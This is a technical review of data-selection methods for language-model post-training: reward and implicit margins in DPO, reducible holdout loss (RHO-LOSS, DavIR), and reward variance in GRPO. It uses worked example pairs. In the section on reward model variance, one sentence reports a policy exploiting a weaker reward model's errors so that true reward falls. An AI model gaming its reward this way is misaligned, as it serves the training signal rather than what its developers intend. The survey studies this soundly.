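In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues studied data selection under the assumption that an oracle supplies the true rewards. They call a pair easy if the gap between its two rewards is large. Easier pairs consistently gave better results than harder ones in reward model training, DPO and GRPO. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training. If the oracle also decides which response counts as chosen, every label is correct, so large gaps must help for some reason other than more reliable labels.

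The advantage was greatest for small models, and it persisted when Wibisono and colleagues used noisy reward estimates. They did not compute implicit margins, so their finding does not contradict the claim that small implicit margins are useful.

Other studies of external margins mostly agree. In *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), a model trained with DPO on 20,000 pairs with large reward gaps reached an average reward of 1.907, compared with 1.859 for one trained on all 80,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Raw and length-controlled win rates both rose with the difference. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* gives a statistical reason why such data helps reward models. When differences are larger and more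 consistent, the loss on a finite sample is closer to the loss on the whole population.

Pang and colleagues suggest why small differences between responses cause trouble in DPO even when the label is right. If two responses are nearly identical, training can lower the probability of both, including the preferred one.

However, the largest possible gap is not always best. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled many responses to each prompt and tried different ways of pairing them. Small gaps did poorly, but large gaps just short of the maximum beat the usual pairing of the best response with the worst by about 3 points. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that influence values in the middle of the range were best.

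### How the methods judge one pair

The shirt problem from the homework example shows how much the methods differ. Suppose a reward model gives the pair an external margin of 8 in favor of the correct solution, compared with 3 for a typical pair in the dataset. A DPO-trained model barely distinguishes the two solutions and gives an m of 0.2, which is an implicit margin of 2 on the BeeS scale when β = 0.1. Suppose also that 28% of the pairs in the dataset have a lower m, and that m is negative for most of those.

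For BeeS, let U be 10 for both margins. For alignment potential, suppose the external margins have a standard deviation of 3 and the shirt pair's likelihood gap is a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose also that the weight is 2.5, the value Huang and colleagues used in most of their selection tests.

| Selection rule | Score of the shirt pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% by implicit margin (Qi and colleagues) | higher than 28% of pairs | drop |
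| Highest 20% by external margin (Wibisono and colleagues) | 8, against a typical 3 | keep |
| Highest 10% by BeeS | 0.71, against 0.96 if both margins were 8 | probably drop |
| Highest 40% by alignment potential | 8/3 − 2.5 × 0.25 = 2.0 | keep |

Qi and colleagues' method and BeeS would probably both drop this pair, although they are supposed to be opposites. The pair's implicit margin is too small for BeeS. It is too large for Qi and colleagues' method, because pairs with negative margins fill the whole 10% that the method keeps. Yet their argument about uncertainty favours exactly this kind of pair. The 10% might include the mislabelled "Lyon" pair, which has an m of −4 and would get a score of 0 from BeeS. Selective DPO, which keeps the half of the data with the lowest held-out loss, would drop both pairs if its held-out models gave similar margins.

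### What could explain the conflicting results

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "margin" for two different measures. On UltraFeedback and three other datasets, Deng and colleagues found almost no correlation between external and implicit margins. Pairs with large positive implicit margins had external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones. We can therefore infer little about one kind of margin from a finding about the other. This is the best-tested of the possible explanations, because Deng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each compared the two kinds in otherwise identical runs.

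Deng and colleagues found large implicit margins useful on most datasets, while Huang and colleagues preferred small ones, probably because they used different models to compute them. Deng and colleagues used a model already trained on 2,000 pairs from the dataset, so a large positive margin is evidence that the label fits the rest of the data. Huang and colleagues used the model they were about to train and ignored the sign, so a large value means only that one response is already much more likely than the other under that model. No one has tested this explanation by computing both scores on the same pairs.

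The conflict between Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both used DPO-trained models and signed margins. The exact choice of scoring model may not matter much. Deng and colleagues found that margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters were strongly correlated, and Qi and colleagues got reward-model scores between 74.9% and 75.9% with three different scoring models. But Qi and colleagues always used fully trained models that other developers had released. Such a model may disagree with a dataset's labels because it learned different preferences, so some pairs with negative margins may have good labels. To check this, researchers could score UltraFeedback with each paper's kind of scoring model and train the same target model on the lowest-margin pairs from each ranking.

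The fraction of data selected may also matter. Deng and colleagues' 2,000 pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%. If wrong labels cluster at the very bottom of the ranking, a larger selection dilutes them with better pairs. This fits the sharp improvement on SHP between 5% and 10%, but Qi and colleagues varied the fraction only on that dataset and only for reward models.

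There is more evidence that model size matters. Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs helped small models most, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the length-controlled gain from BeeS was 6.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Size could also explain part of the conflict over pairs with the lowest implicit margins, because Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them and Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter one. Neither group repeated that test at the other size.

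Label noise probably explains some of the benefit of large margins. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Wibisono and colleagues found the same benefit with an oracle. None of these studies compared small and large implicit margins while varying the share of wrong labels. Such a comparison would show how much noise makes small margins harmful.

Finally, the meaning of a margin depends on how developers built the pairs. Many sample N responses to a prompt and label the best one as chosen. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the rejected response is an independent random draw. A reward model trained on such pairs learns a margin of about (N − 1) log(F₁/F₂) between two responses, where F₁ and F₂ are the shares of possible responses that are no better than the first and the second. If the first response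 is better than 90% of the others and the second is better than 50%, the margin between these same two responses is about 0.6 for N = 2 and 5.3 for N = 10.

A drawback of a larger N is that the data contains few comparisons between mediocre and bad responses, because the chosen response almost always comes from the top of the range. With N = 10, the chosen response comes from the lower half about once in 1,000 pairs, compared with once in four for N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a large N is better when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. Their experiments on synthetic and real preferences support this. The best margin could therefore depend on the amount of data as well as the model.

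Raising the minimum margin also changes which responses are in the pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5 cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The average rating of the chosen responses stayed near 6, but the average for the rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92. A model trained on the smaller set mostly learns to avoid very bad answers, which it may rarely give anyway.

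A margin threshold that works on one dataset may not suit another. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose margin exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 99.9th percentile sharply reduced performance on a dataset with small reward gaps and led to repetitive text. On a dataset with large gaps, lowering the threshold to the 95th percentile weakened the results.

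## Does subtracting the loss that training cannot remove give a better measure?

Useful pairs and mislabelled pairs can have equally high losses, but learning from other data should lower the loss only on the useful ones. Reducible loss is meant to measure the part of the loss that training can remove. It is an example's current loss minus its loss under a model trained on held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues introduced it as reducible holdout loss and called the method of selecting examples by it RHO-LOSS. The method works well on images with noisy labels. The results for language models are weaker, and at the start of DPO the subtraction doesn't change the ranking of examples.

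### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a model has trained on data D, and a developer wants to add the one example d that would most lower the loss on a held-out set H. Training on every candidate in turn would take far too much compute. Bayes' rule offers a shortcut for an ideal learner, one that updates its beliefs exactly. Such a learner's joint probability for the labels of d and H can be written in two ways:

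p(d | D) × p(H | D, d) = p(H | D) × p(d | D, H)

Here p(d | D) is the probability of d's label after training on D, and the other terms work the same way. Taking logarithms, and writing L for the loss −log p, gives

L(H | D) − L(H | D, d) = L(d | D) − L(d | D, H)

The left side is how much training on d would lower the total held-out loss, which is what the developer wants to know. The right side is how much training on H lowers the loss on d. So the developer can train on H and see which candidates become easier to predict. If training on H raises the probability of d's label from 30% to 74%, the loss on d falls from 1.2 to 0.3, and training on d would lower the total loss on H by the same 0.9.

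The derivation assumes that a prompt without its label reveals nothing about the labels of other prompts. Mindermann and colleagues also need three approximations to make the score practical:

1. They train neural networks in the ordinary way, which is not exact Bayesian updating.
2. They train the second model on H alone instead of on D and H together, so they need to compute its losses only once.
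3. They make the second model smaller than the one in training.

At each training step, the method draws a large batch at random, computes every example's reducible loss, and trains on the tenth with the highest reducible loss. It treats the examples in a batch as independent, so it can select both of two near-copies.

They checked the approximations on handwritten digits with 10% random labels, comparing the scores with those from an ensemble of five networks retrained to convergence after every step. The rank correlation was 0.75 for a single network, 0.63 once they stopped updating the second model, and 0.51 once they also cut that model to a quarter of its size. Some of this decline arises because the runs select different data and diverge. Still, a correlation of 0.51 on an easy dataset means the derivation is more of a motivation for the practical score than a guarantee.

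### Four pairs

The next table applies the score to four pairs from the homework example, with invented losses from partway through training.

| Pair | Current loss | Held-out loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, "Paris" chosen (already known) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Two good answers on photosynthesis (coin flip) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Capital of France, "Lyon" chosen (mislabelled) | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
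| Price of the shirt (learnable) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Loss ranks the mislabelled pair first, while reducible loss ranks the learnable pair first and the mislabelled one last. Selective DPO ranks by the subtracted term alone, so it would put the "Paris" pair first and the shirt pair second. This ranking avoids bad labels but doesn't separate pairs the model already knows from pairs it could still learn.

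Reducible loss can also screen out the catalogue pair, which teaches a shop's house style, if H contains only school questions. A model trained on H would learn nothing about catalogue codes, so its loss on that pair would stay high and the reducible loss would be near zero. If H is instead a random sample of training data full of catalogue pairs, the pair will score well, so the developer needs to choose an H that reflects the goal.

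In DPO, every pair has a current loss of 0.69 at the first step, so its reducible loss is 0.69 minus its held-out loss. Ranking pairs by reducible loss therefore gives the same order that Selective DPO uses. The two rankings differ later only if the developer recomputes the current loss during training.

### Results on images

Mindermann and colleagues compared RHO-LOSS with other selection rules that keep a tenth of each batch. The table gives the final test accuracy in per cent. Clothing-1M contains about a million clothing pictures from the web, many of them mislabelled. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

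| Training images | Random | Highest loss | Lowest held-out loss | Highest reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70 | 65 | 48 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 90 | 60 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomised | 85 | 28 | 62 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomised | 50 | 4 | 43 | 60 |

With clean labels, selecting by loss beat random selection on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on CIFAR-100 (42% accuracy against 54%). When 10% of the labels were random, the accuracy from selecting by loss fell sharply on both. Selecting by held-out loss alone did badly throughout, which seems to conflict with Selective DPO's good results. A likely reason is that Mindermann and colleagues kept only the easiest tenth of each batch over many epochs, so the network kept seeing images it had already learned, whereas Selective DPO keeps half the pairs.

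Part of RHO-LOSS's lead in accuracy probably comes from extra data. In the CIFAR tests, every method trained on half of the images, but RHO-LOSS also drew on the other half through the held-out model. In another test, Mindermann and colleagues scored each half of the data with a model trained on the other half, as Selective DPO does, so RHO-LOSS had no data that random selection lacked. Its lead on clean CIFAR-100 fell from 7 points to 0.3, although it still reached 65% accuracy in 87 epochs instead of 142.

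The savings in compute are also smaller than the savings in steps. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS reached 69% accuracy in 2 epochs, while random selection needed 30. But choosing 32 images from 320 takes 320 forward passes, and training on 32 takes as much compute as about 96, so each step uses more than four times the usual compute. RHO-LOSS matched random selection's best accuracy with 2.7 times less compute, including the compute used to train the held-out model. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which tests RHO-LOSS on language models, excludes the compute used to train and run the held-out model, on the grounds that developers can reuse its scores in many runs.

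### DavIR and the length of the text

Applying the same subtraction to language models introduces a bias towards short texts. Each token in a long text has more context before it, so the later tokens are easier to predict and the average loss per token is lower. There is then less loss to remove. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DavIR*, found that plain subtraction gave its highest scores to very short examples. Their own score is the relative drop in loss:

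DavIR score = (loss before fine-tuning − loss after fine-tuning) / loss before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning lowers the loss per token from 3.0 to 2.0 on a short answer and from 1.0 to 0.5 on a long one, subtraction gives the short answer a higher score (1.0 against 0.5), while DavIR gives the long one a higher score (50% against 33%). On Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by a language model, DavIR reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.75 to 0.30 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. But on a set of programming problems, it raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.62 for the same model.

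DavIR also differs from RHO-LOSS in its second model, which Zhou and colleagues fine-tune on the very examples it scores. Nothing is held out, so a wrong answer that the model memorises can look highly learnable. (Zhou and colleagues use the word "learnability" for this score. Papers on reinforcement learning use it for success variance, which is a different quantity.)

Zhou and colleagues connect the score to DPO through the implicit reward. If we leave out the term that depends only on the prompt, DPO's reward for a response is β times the drop in the response's total loss from the reference policy π₀ to the trained model π. When π₀ and π are the models before and after fine-tuning, ranking by the total drop in loss is therefore the same as ranking by implicit reward. The implicit margin of a preference pair is β times the difference between the drop in loss on the chosen response and the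 drop on the rejected one. The identity is exact, but it doesn't show that the selected answers are good, because π has only learned to imitate the dataset. A high reward means that π imitates the answer much better than π₀ does. Dividing by the initial loss also breaks the identity, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

Their best-known result is that 3,000 Alpaca examples, about 6% of the set, gave better answers than the full set for LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers to 800 prompts and one human annotator judged 100. The abstract extends the 6% result to Gemma models, but the paper's own figures for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma do not support this. They are AlpacaEval win rates in per cent:

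| Examples used | Random | Highest loss drop (subtraction) | Highest DavIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 |
| 5,000 | 15.9 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
| 6,000 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 20.2 |
| 10,000 | 17.6 | 16.7 | 19.7 |
| All 52,000 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

With 3,000 examples, DavIR did no better than random selection and far worse than the full set. With 6,000, about 12% of the data, it did better than the full set. Plain subtraction did worse than random selection at all eight sizes tested. Zhou and colleagues report p-values close to zero for DavIR's advantages, but they computed these by treating 1,000 resamples of the same 805 questions as separate observations, which can make almost any difference look significant. At 6,000 examples, the 95% intervals for DavIR (17.7 to 22.7) and the full set (15.9 to 20.6) overlap.

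On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DavIR gave no clear gain, and accuracy kept rising as the training set grew. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-7B may have been too weak at maths to learn from a small set, or that loss may be a poor measure of whether a model has learned to solve such problems. The top-scoring Alpaca examples fit the second suggestion. They include questions asking for the product of 6 and 2 and for the three primary colours, and the model very probably knew the answers already. Fine-tuning may have taught it mainly how to phrase them. A ratio also favours examples with little left to learn, because a drop in loss from 0.05 to 0.01 is 80%, while the shirt pair's drop from 1.2 to 0.3 is 75%.

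Plain subtraction did better when Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it during supervised fine-tuning in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*. They rescored the examples at each step, used a larger model for the second loss and kept half of every batch. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average scores over four tasks and four seeds were 53.7% for RHO-LOSS, 52.6% for a random half and 54.2% for the whole batch. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they were 68.0%, 66.8% and 68.5%. Selecting by loss alone gave 52.8% and 67.0%, so the subtraction accounts for most of the small gain over random selection. They were comparing RHO-LOSS with their own method, so they had less reason to tune it.

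### Tests on preference pairs

Ling Zhang, Xianliang Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on preference pairs in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*. Their method puts the three most similar held-out examples into the prompt and measures how much they lower the model's loss on the training example, so it needs no second model. This assumes that putting examples in a prompt has roughly the same effect as training on them. They turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 within each batch, so training uses most pairs to some extent.

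They trained four models with DPO on UltraFeedback and on SHP-2, a set of human preferences between forum answers. The held-out pairs for SHP-2 were all about baking. GPT-4o judged which model's answers were closer to the preferred answers in a test set. The new method beat unweighted DPO in 61% to 65% of comparisons on UltraFeedback and 70% to 80% on SHP-2. It won an average of 50% of comparisons against weights based on RHO-LOSS across the eight combinations of model and dataset, so RHO-LOSS presumably beats unweighted training too. In a supervised fine-tuning run, the in-context scores added about 1.5% to the training time and RHO-LOSS added about 10%.

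These results provide little evidence on whether the subtraction itself helps. By default, Ling Zhang and colleagues compute the scores once, before training, when every pair has the same standard DPO loss. Both scores then depend only on the second term, as in Selective DPO. The researchers also tested SimPO, which has no reference policy, so pairs start with different losses and the subtraction can matter. The results were similar, but the researchers did not compare either score with held-out loss alone. In the main experiments, the held-out pairs were also part of the training data, so some of the benefit may come from giving those pairs more weight.

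Zhou and colleagues also tried their idea in preference tuning, where they divided each response's implicit reward by its loss under the reference policy. This changes the DPO loss for every pair but doesn't select pairs. LossDiff is closer to their idea. Zhang and colleagues use it as a substitute for influence that takes less compute, and a later section covers it.

### Weak held-out models

A held-out model can be weak in general and still be useful if it can tell predictable labels from unpredictable ones. Mindermann and colleagues got equally large speedups from a scoring network with 21 times fewer parameters than the one in training, even though its accuracy was 7 to 11.5 points lower. The smaller network was good enough because, like a larger one, it couldn't predict the randomised labels. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) also uses a small model to compute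 the subtracted loss.

This is riskier when the useful examples are hard. If the held-out model can't do percentages, its loss on the shirt pair might be 1.2 instead of 0.3. The reducible loss then drops from 0.9 to zero, and the developer discards the pair. A held-out model that has learned nothing is worse. If it gives every pair a loss of 0.69, subtracting that loss leaves the order unchanged, and the mislabelled "Lyon" pair ranks first again with a score of 2.31.

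Even a good model may be the wrong one for choosing training examples. Zhou and colleagues used LLaMA-7B's own losses to choose 8,000 examples for it, then compared the resulting model with one trained on the full data. The model trained on the chosen examples won on more prompts than it lost, by a margin of 12.5% of the prompts. With examples chosen using the 13-billion-parameter model, it lost on more prompts than it won, by a margin of 17.5%.

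RHO-LOSS undervalues rare examples in a similar way. In a version of CIFAR-100 where 80% of the images came from 20 classes, it selected somewhat fewer images from the other 80 classes than random selection did, because the held-out model had seen few of them. This helps average accuracy but could be a problem for a developer who cares about unusual requests.

### Scores that go stale

Both terms of the score can become outdated. If a developer computes the current loss only once, the shirt pair keeps its score of 0.9 long after the model has learned it. Ling Zhang and colleagues tested more frequent updates in a supervised fine-tuning run. A model trained with scores recomputed five times won 52.8% of comparisons against one trained with the initial scores, and a model trained with scores recomputed nine times won 51.6%. The gain was small, perhaps because the weights changed slowly. The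 correlation between the first and last of five sets was still 0.71.

The held-out loss becomes outdated when the model in training becomes better than the held-out model. Suppose the held-out model never learned compound interest and has a loss of 1.4 on a pair about it. Once the main model's loss reaches 0.9, the pair scores −0.5, although further training might bring the loss down to 0.2. *BLADE* (2026) describes this problem in further pretraining on a new domain, where a fixed scoring model lags behind once the main model has learned the basics. It periodically restarts the scoring model from the main model's current parameters. The results barely depended on how often this happened, so an interval as long as 2,000 steps was enough.

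Updating the held-out model can also lower accuracy. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels randomised, Mindermann and colleagues got a final accuracy of 86.1% when they kept training the held-out model on the selected images, compared with 88.6% when they left it fixed. The updated model got worse over time and selected more mislabelled images. They attribute this to training it on images chosen to suit the main model, and suggest that mixing in held-out data might help.

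### Biases that both sets of labels share

Reducible loss protects against wrong labels only if the held-out model can't predict them. Mindermann and colleagues tested systematic errors on handwritten digits by relabelling easily confused classes half the time, for example calling a 2 a 5. RHO-LOSS worked well, but the relabelling was random, so the held-out model still couldn't predict the errors. If every 2 in both the training and held-out sets had been labelled 5, the held-out model would have learned the rule and the wrong labels would have scored well.

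Preference data can easily contain errors of this kind. Suppose annotators tend to choose the longer answer even when it is worse. A held-out model trained on their labels learns this bias and might have a loss of 0.3 on a pair where they chose a longer, worse answer. If the model in training has not yet learned it, its loss might be 1.2, and the pair would score 0.9, the same as the shirt pair. A larger held-out set with the same bias would only make the held-out model more confident.

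The remedy is to have different, more careful annotators label the held-out set. If they don't share the preference for length, the held-out loss on that pair might be 1.5 and its reducible loss −0.3. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that an unbiased held-out set could remove biases from the training data in this way, though they did not test it. Ling Zhang and colleagues took their UltraFeedback held-out pairs from the highly rated pairs in the training set. GPT-4 rated the whole dataset, so any bias it has would affect the training, held-out and test labels, and learning that bias could raise the reported win rates.

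## When does reward variance show how much a prompt can teach?

In reinforcement learning, developers estimate how much a prompt can teach without a finished response attached. They usually do this with reward variance, the spread of rewards across the responses that the current model samples for that prompt. A prompt with zero variance adds nothing to the update, while one with high variance can produce a large update, though not necessarily a useful one.

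### Why equal rewards give no signal

A policy-gradient method moves the model's parameters in the direction of the average of r × ∇log π(y | x), where r is the reward for response y to prompt x. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. The average of ∇log π(y | x) over the model's own responses is therefore zero. If every response earns the same reward, the average update is that reward times zero, no matter how high or low the reward is.

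In a small sample the terms would not cancel exactly, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which makes each response's contribution exactly zero. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is zero here too, so developers set the advantage to zero.

Now suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves the prompt with probability p. The average reward is p. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average squared reward is also p, so the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). This success variance is 0 when the model always fails or always succeeds, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and at its maximum of 0.25 when it succeeds half the time.

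The same quantity appears in the gradient. Let g₁ be the average of ∇log π(y | x) over right answers and g₀ the average over wrong ones.

1. Wrong answers earn nothing, so the gradient of the average reward is p × g₁.
2. The average over all responses is zero, so p × g₁ + (1 − p) × g₀ = 0.
3. Combining the two, the gradient is p(1 − p) × (g₁ − g₀).

Success variance doesn't measure the second factor, which depends on how differently right and wrong answers would change the parameters. It therefore sets an upper bound on the size of the gradient, but high variance doesn't guarantee a large gradient. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of this kind in *LILO* for several policy-gradient algorithms, under some simplifying assumptions.

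In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation leaves a gradient of √(p(1 − p)) × (g₁ − g₀). If g₁ − g₀ stays the same, a prompt with a 10% success rate produces a gradient 60% as large as one with a 50% success rate, compared with 36% without the division. The division therefore weakens the dependence on variance but doesn't remove it. Foster and colleagues argue that it removes the dependence altogether, but Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, prove that the GRPO gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation, which agrees with this formula.

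### What eight responses can show

A developer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from a few responses. If the model solves a prompt 10% of the time, the chance that eight responses are all wrong is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The table gives the chance that all the responses to a prompt get the same reward.

| Success rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
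| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 2% or 98% | 85% | 72% | 52% |

Skipping an all-wrong group for the current step loses nothing, because the group would not have changed the model. But dropping the prompt for good is a mistake, because the model may still solve it sometimes. If a model solves each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, about 430 of them will get eight wrong responses out of eight, and a developer who dropped prompts on that basis would lose them.

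The estimates are also rough when the results are mixed. For a prompt with a true success variance of 0.09, eight responses give an estimate of 0 in 43% of cases, 0.11 in 38%, and at least 0.19 in 19%. A rule that keeps the prompts with the highest estimates will therefore keep some whose estimates are high by chance.

### Low variance and slow training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how low variance affects a whole training run in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They compared reward models instead of prompts, averaging each model's reward variance over all the training prompts. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. Variance instead depends on how far apart the scores are. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly sampled responses, so it measures the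 external margins between the language model's own responses.

Suppose two reward models score three equally likely answers. One gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both rank the answers correctly, but the first model's rewards have 400 times the variance.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. In this example, the minimum time would be about seven times as long with the second reward model. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the model is slow to leave the flat region. The theorem gives only a minimum time, so training can still be slow when variance is high.

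They also prove, for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one. Training is slow if the accurate reward model gives almost the same score to all the responses the language model is likely to write, even though it ranks them correctly, whereas the inaccurate one speeds up training by scoring a single good response much higher than the rest, which it ranks badly.

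To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used the reward model ArmoRM in place of human judgement. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of pairs. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it had perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The table shows how each property correlated with the gain in reward after one pass through the prompts. "Training reward" comes from the reward model used in training, and "true reward" comes from ArmoRM.

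| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in training reward | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations for accuracy do not mean that accuracy is harmful. They rest on only six reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship changes with the choice of reward models. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the language model's own responses fell together, so they can't separate the two effects. The perfectly accurate model can, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did.

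In the first couple of passes, training on one of the weaker reward models even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off earlier and could fall as the language model exploited the weaker reward model's errors.

These runs used RLOO, which subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences in reward, so low variance may slow GRPO down less.

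### Selecting prompts by success variance

Foster and colleagues tested variance as a way to choose training questions. At each step, their method, LILO, draws four times as many questions as it needs, generates eight answers to each, and trains on the quarter with the highest success variance. They used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three policy-gradient algorithms. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent, and its last column shows how many times fewer steps LILO needed to match the ordinary method's best accuracy.

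| Algorithm | Training questions | Without LILO | With LILO | Saving in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1 | 21.8 | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K (school problems) | 51.1 | 53.2 | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8 | 24.9 | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2 | 55.9 | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (mixed problems) | 35.5 | 37.1 | 1.5× |

The improvement appears in all five rows, although the threefold saving in the paper's summary holds only for VinePPO. With PPO, generating the extra answers lengthened each step from 220 to 280 seconds. Training on MATH took 2.5 times fewer steps to reach the same accuracy, so it was about twice as fast overall. VinePPO already generates hundreds of answers per question, so the extra ones add little time.

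Selecting problems within a narrower range of success rates may also help. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) generated 16 answers per problem, kept only problems with a success rate in a chosen range, and continued until the batch was full. They tested two Qwen2.5 models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

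| Problems kept | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3 | 39.6 |
| Any with mixed results | 27.3 | 39.9 |
| Success rate between 30% and 70% | 30.1 | 41.8 |

Most of the gain came from dropping problems with mixed results but low variance. This supports using variance as a graded score, not just to remove problems that give no signal.

The differences are uncertain, however. With the smaller model, removing only the all-wrong problems gave 24.9% and removing only the all-right ones gave 24.2%, both lower than with no filter. Neither kind of problem gives GRPO any signal about correctness, so replacing them should not have hurt. Either the results vary by a point or two between runs, or the separate rewards for format and language had some effect. The tests are also small, so one more correct answer on AIME, a competition with 30 problems, raises the five-benchmark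 average by 0.7 points. Bae and colleagues report a 12-point gain for the larger model on another competition, AMC, but this is relative to the model before reinforcement learning. The gain over ordinary GRPO is 4.8 points.

The improvement was smaller for models that read both images and text. *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew half of each batch at random and the other half with probabilities proportional to a score that combines success variance with the variety of the model's answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 52.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.8% with ordinary GRPO.

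In separate runs with fewer answers per prompt, Leng and colleagues got 51.2% using success variance alone, 51.0% using variety alone and 52.3% with an 80:20 mix. Changing how often they updated the scores moved the average between 50.9% and 52.3% without a clear pattern, so the mix's 1.1-point gain over success variance alone could be partly noise.

### Finding high-variance prompts with fewer responses

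LILO and online filtering both generate responses that they then discard. Jiang and colleagues avoid this with a method called VIGOR, which uses every response in the update:

1. Generate two responses to every prompt in the batch.
2. Keep the half of the prompts with the highest reward variance, and generate four more responses to each.
3. Halve the set again and generate eight more, then halve it once more and generate 16.

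This averages eight responses per prompt, the same as in the GRPO runs it is compared with, but prompts kept through every round get 30. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, VIGOR reached a target score in mathematics with 2.3 times fewer responses than GRPO. Across four models, its final average was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher. In a coding test with three seeds, the share of problems where the model's program passed every check rose from 44.0% to 45.7%.

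The first pass is rough, because two responses to a prompt the model solves half the time will get the same reward half the time. Selecting prompts by variance still worked better than selecting them by difficulty or at random in the same set-up.

Predicting success rates can save more computation. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the results from all earlier prompts to predict the success rate of each prompt, including prompts the language model had never tried. They chose varied prompts with predicted success rates near 50%. Training was up to twice as fast as with uniform sampling. The method also matched or beat selection methods that try out candidate prompts first, while using up to 69% less computation to generate responses.

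### The hardest prompts and single prompts

Other experiments favour prompts that the model usually fails. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) compared easy, medium, hard and random subsets for GRPO. Training on the hardest 10%, those the starting model failed most often, improved performance by up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy examples. Only the models trained on hard examples made meaningful gains on the 2025 AIME. According to Foster and colleagues, the developers of Kimi 1.5 similarly sampled questions in proportion to how often the model failed them.

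Pikus and colleagues attribute their result to reward variance. Easy prompts soon reach a 100% success rate and stop giving a signal, while hard ones keep producing mixed results. Suppose the success rate at four stages of training is 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% on a hard prompt, and 80%, 90%, 97% and 100% on an easy one. The easy prompt starts with the higher success variance, 0.16 against 0.09, but over the four stages the variances add up to 0.76 for the hard prompt and 0.28 for the easy one.

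The conflict is therefore mainly with choosing prompts once, before training. Bae and colleagues also tested this approach by keeping only problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. The smaller model then scored 26.3%, the same as with no filter. It scored 29.8% when they applied the same range to current success rates throughout training.

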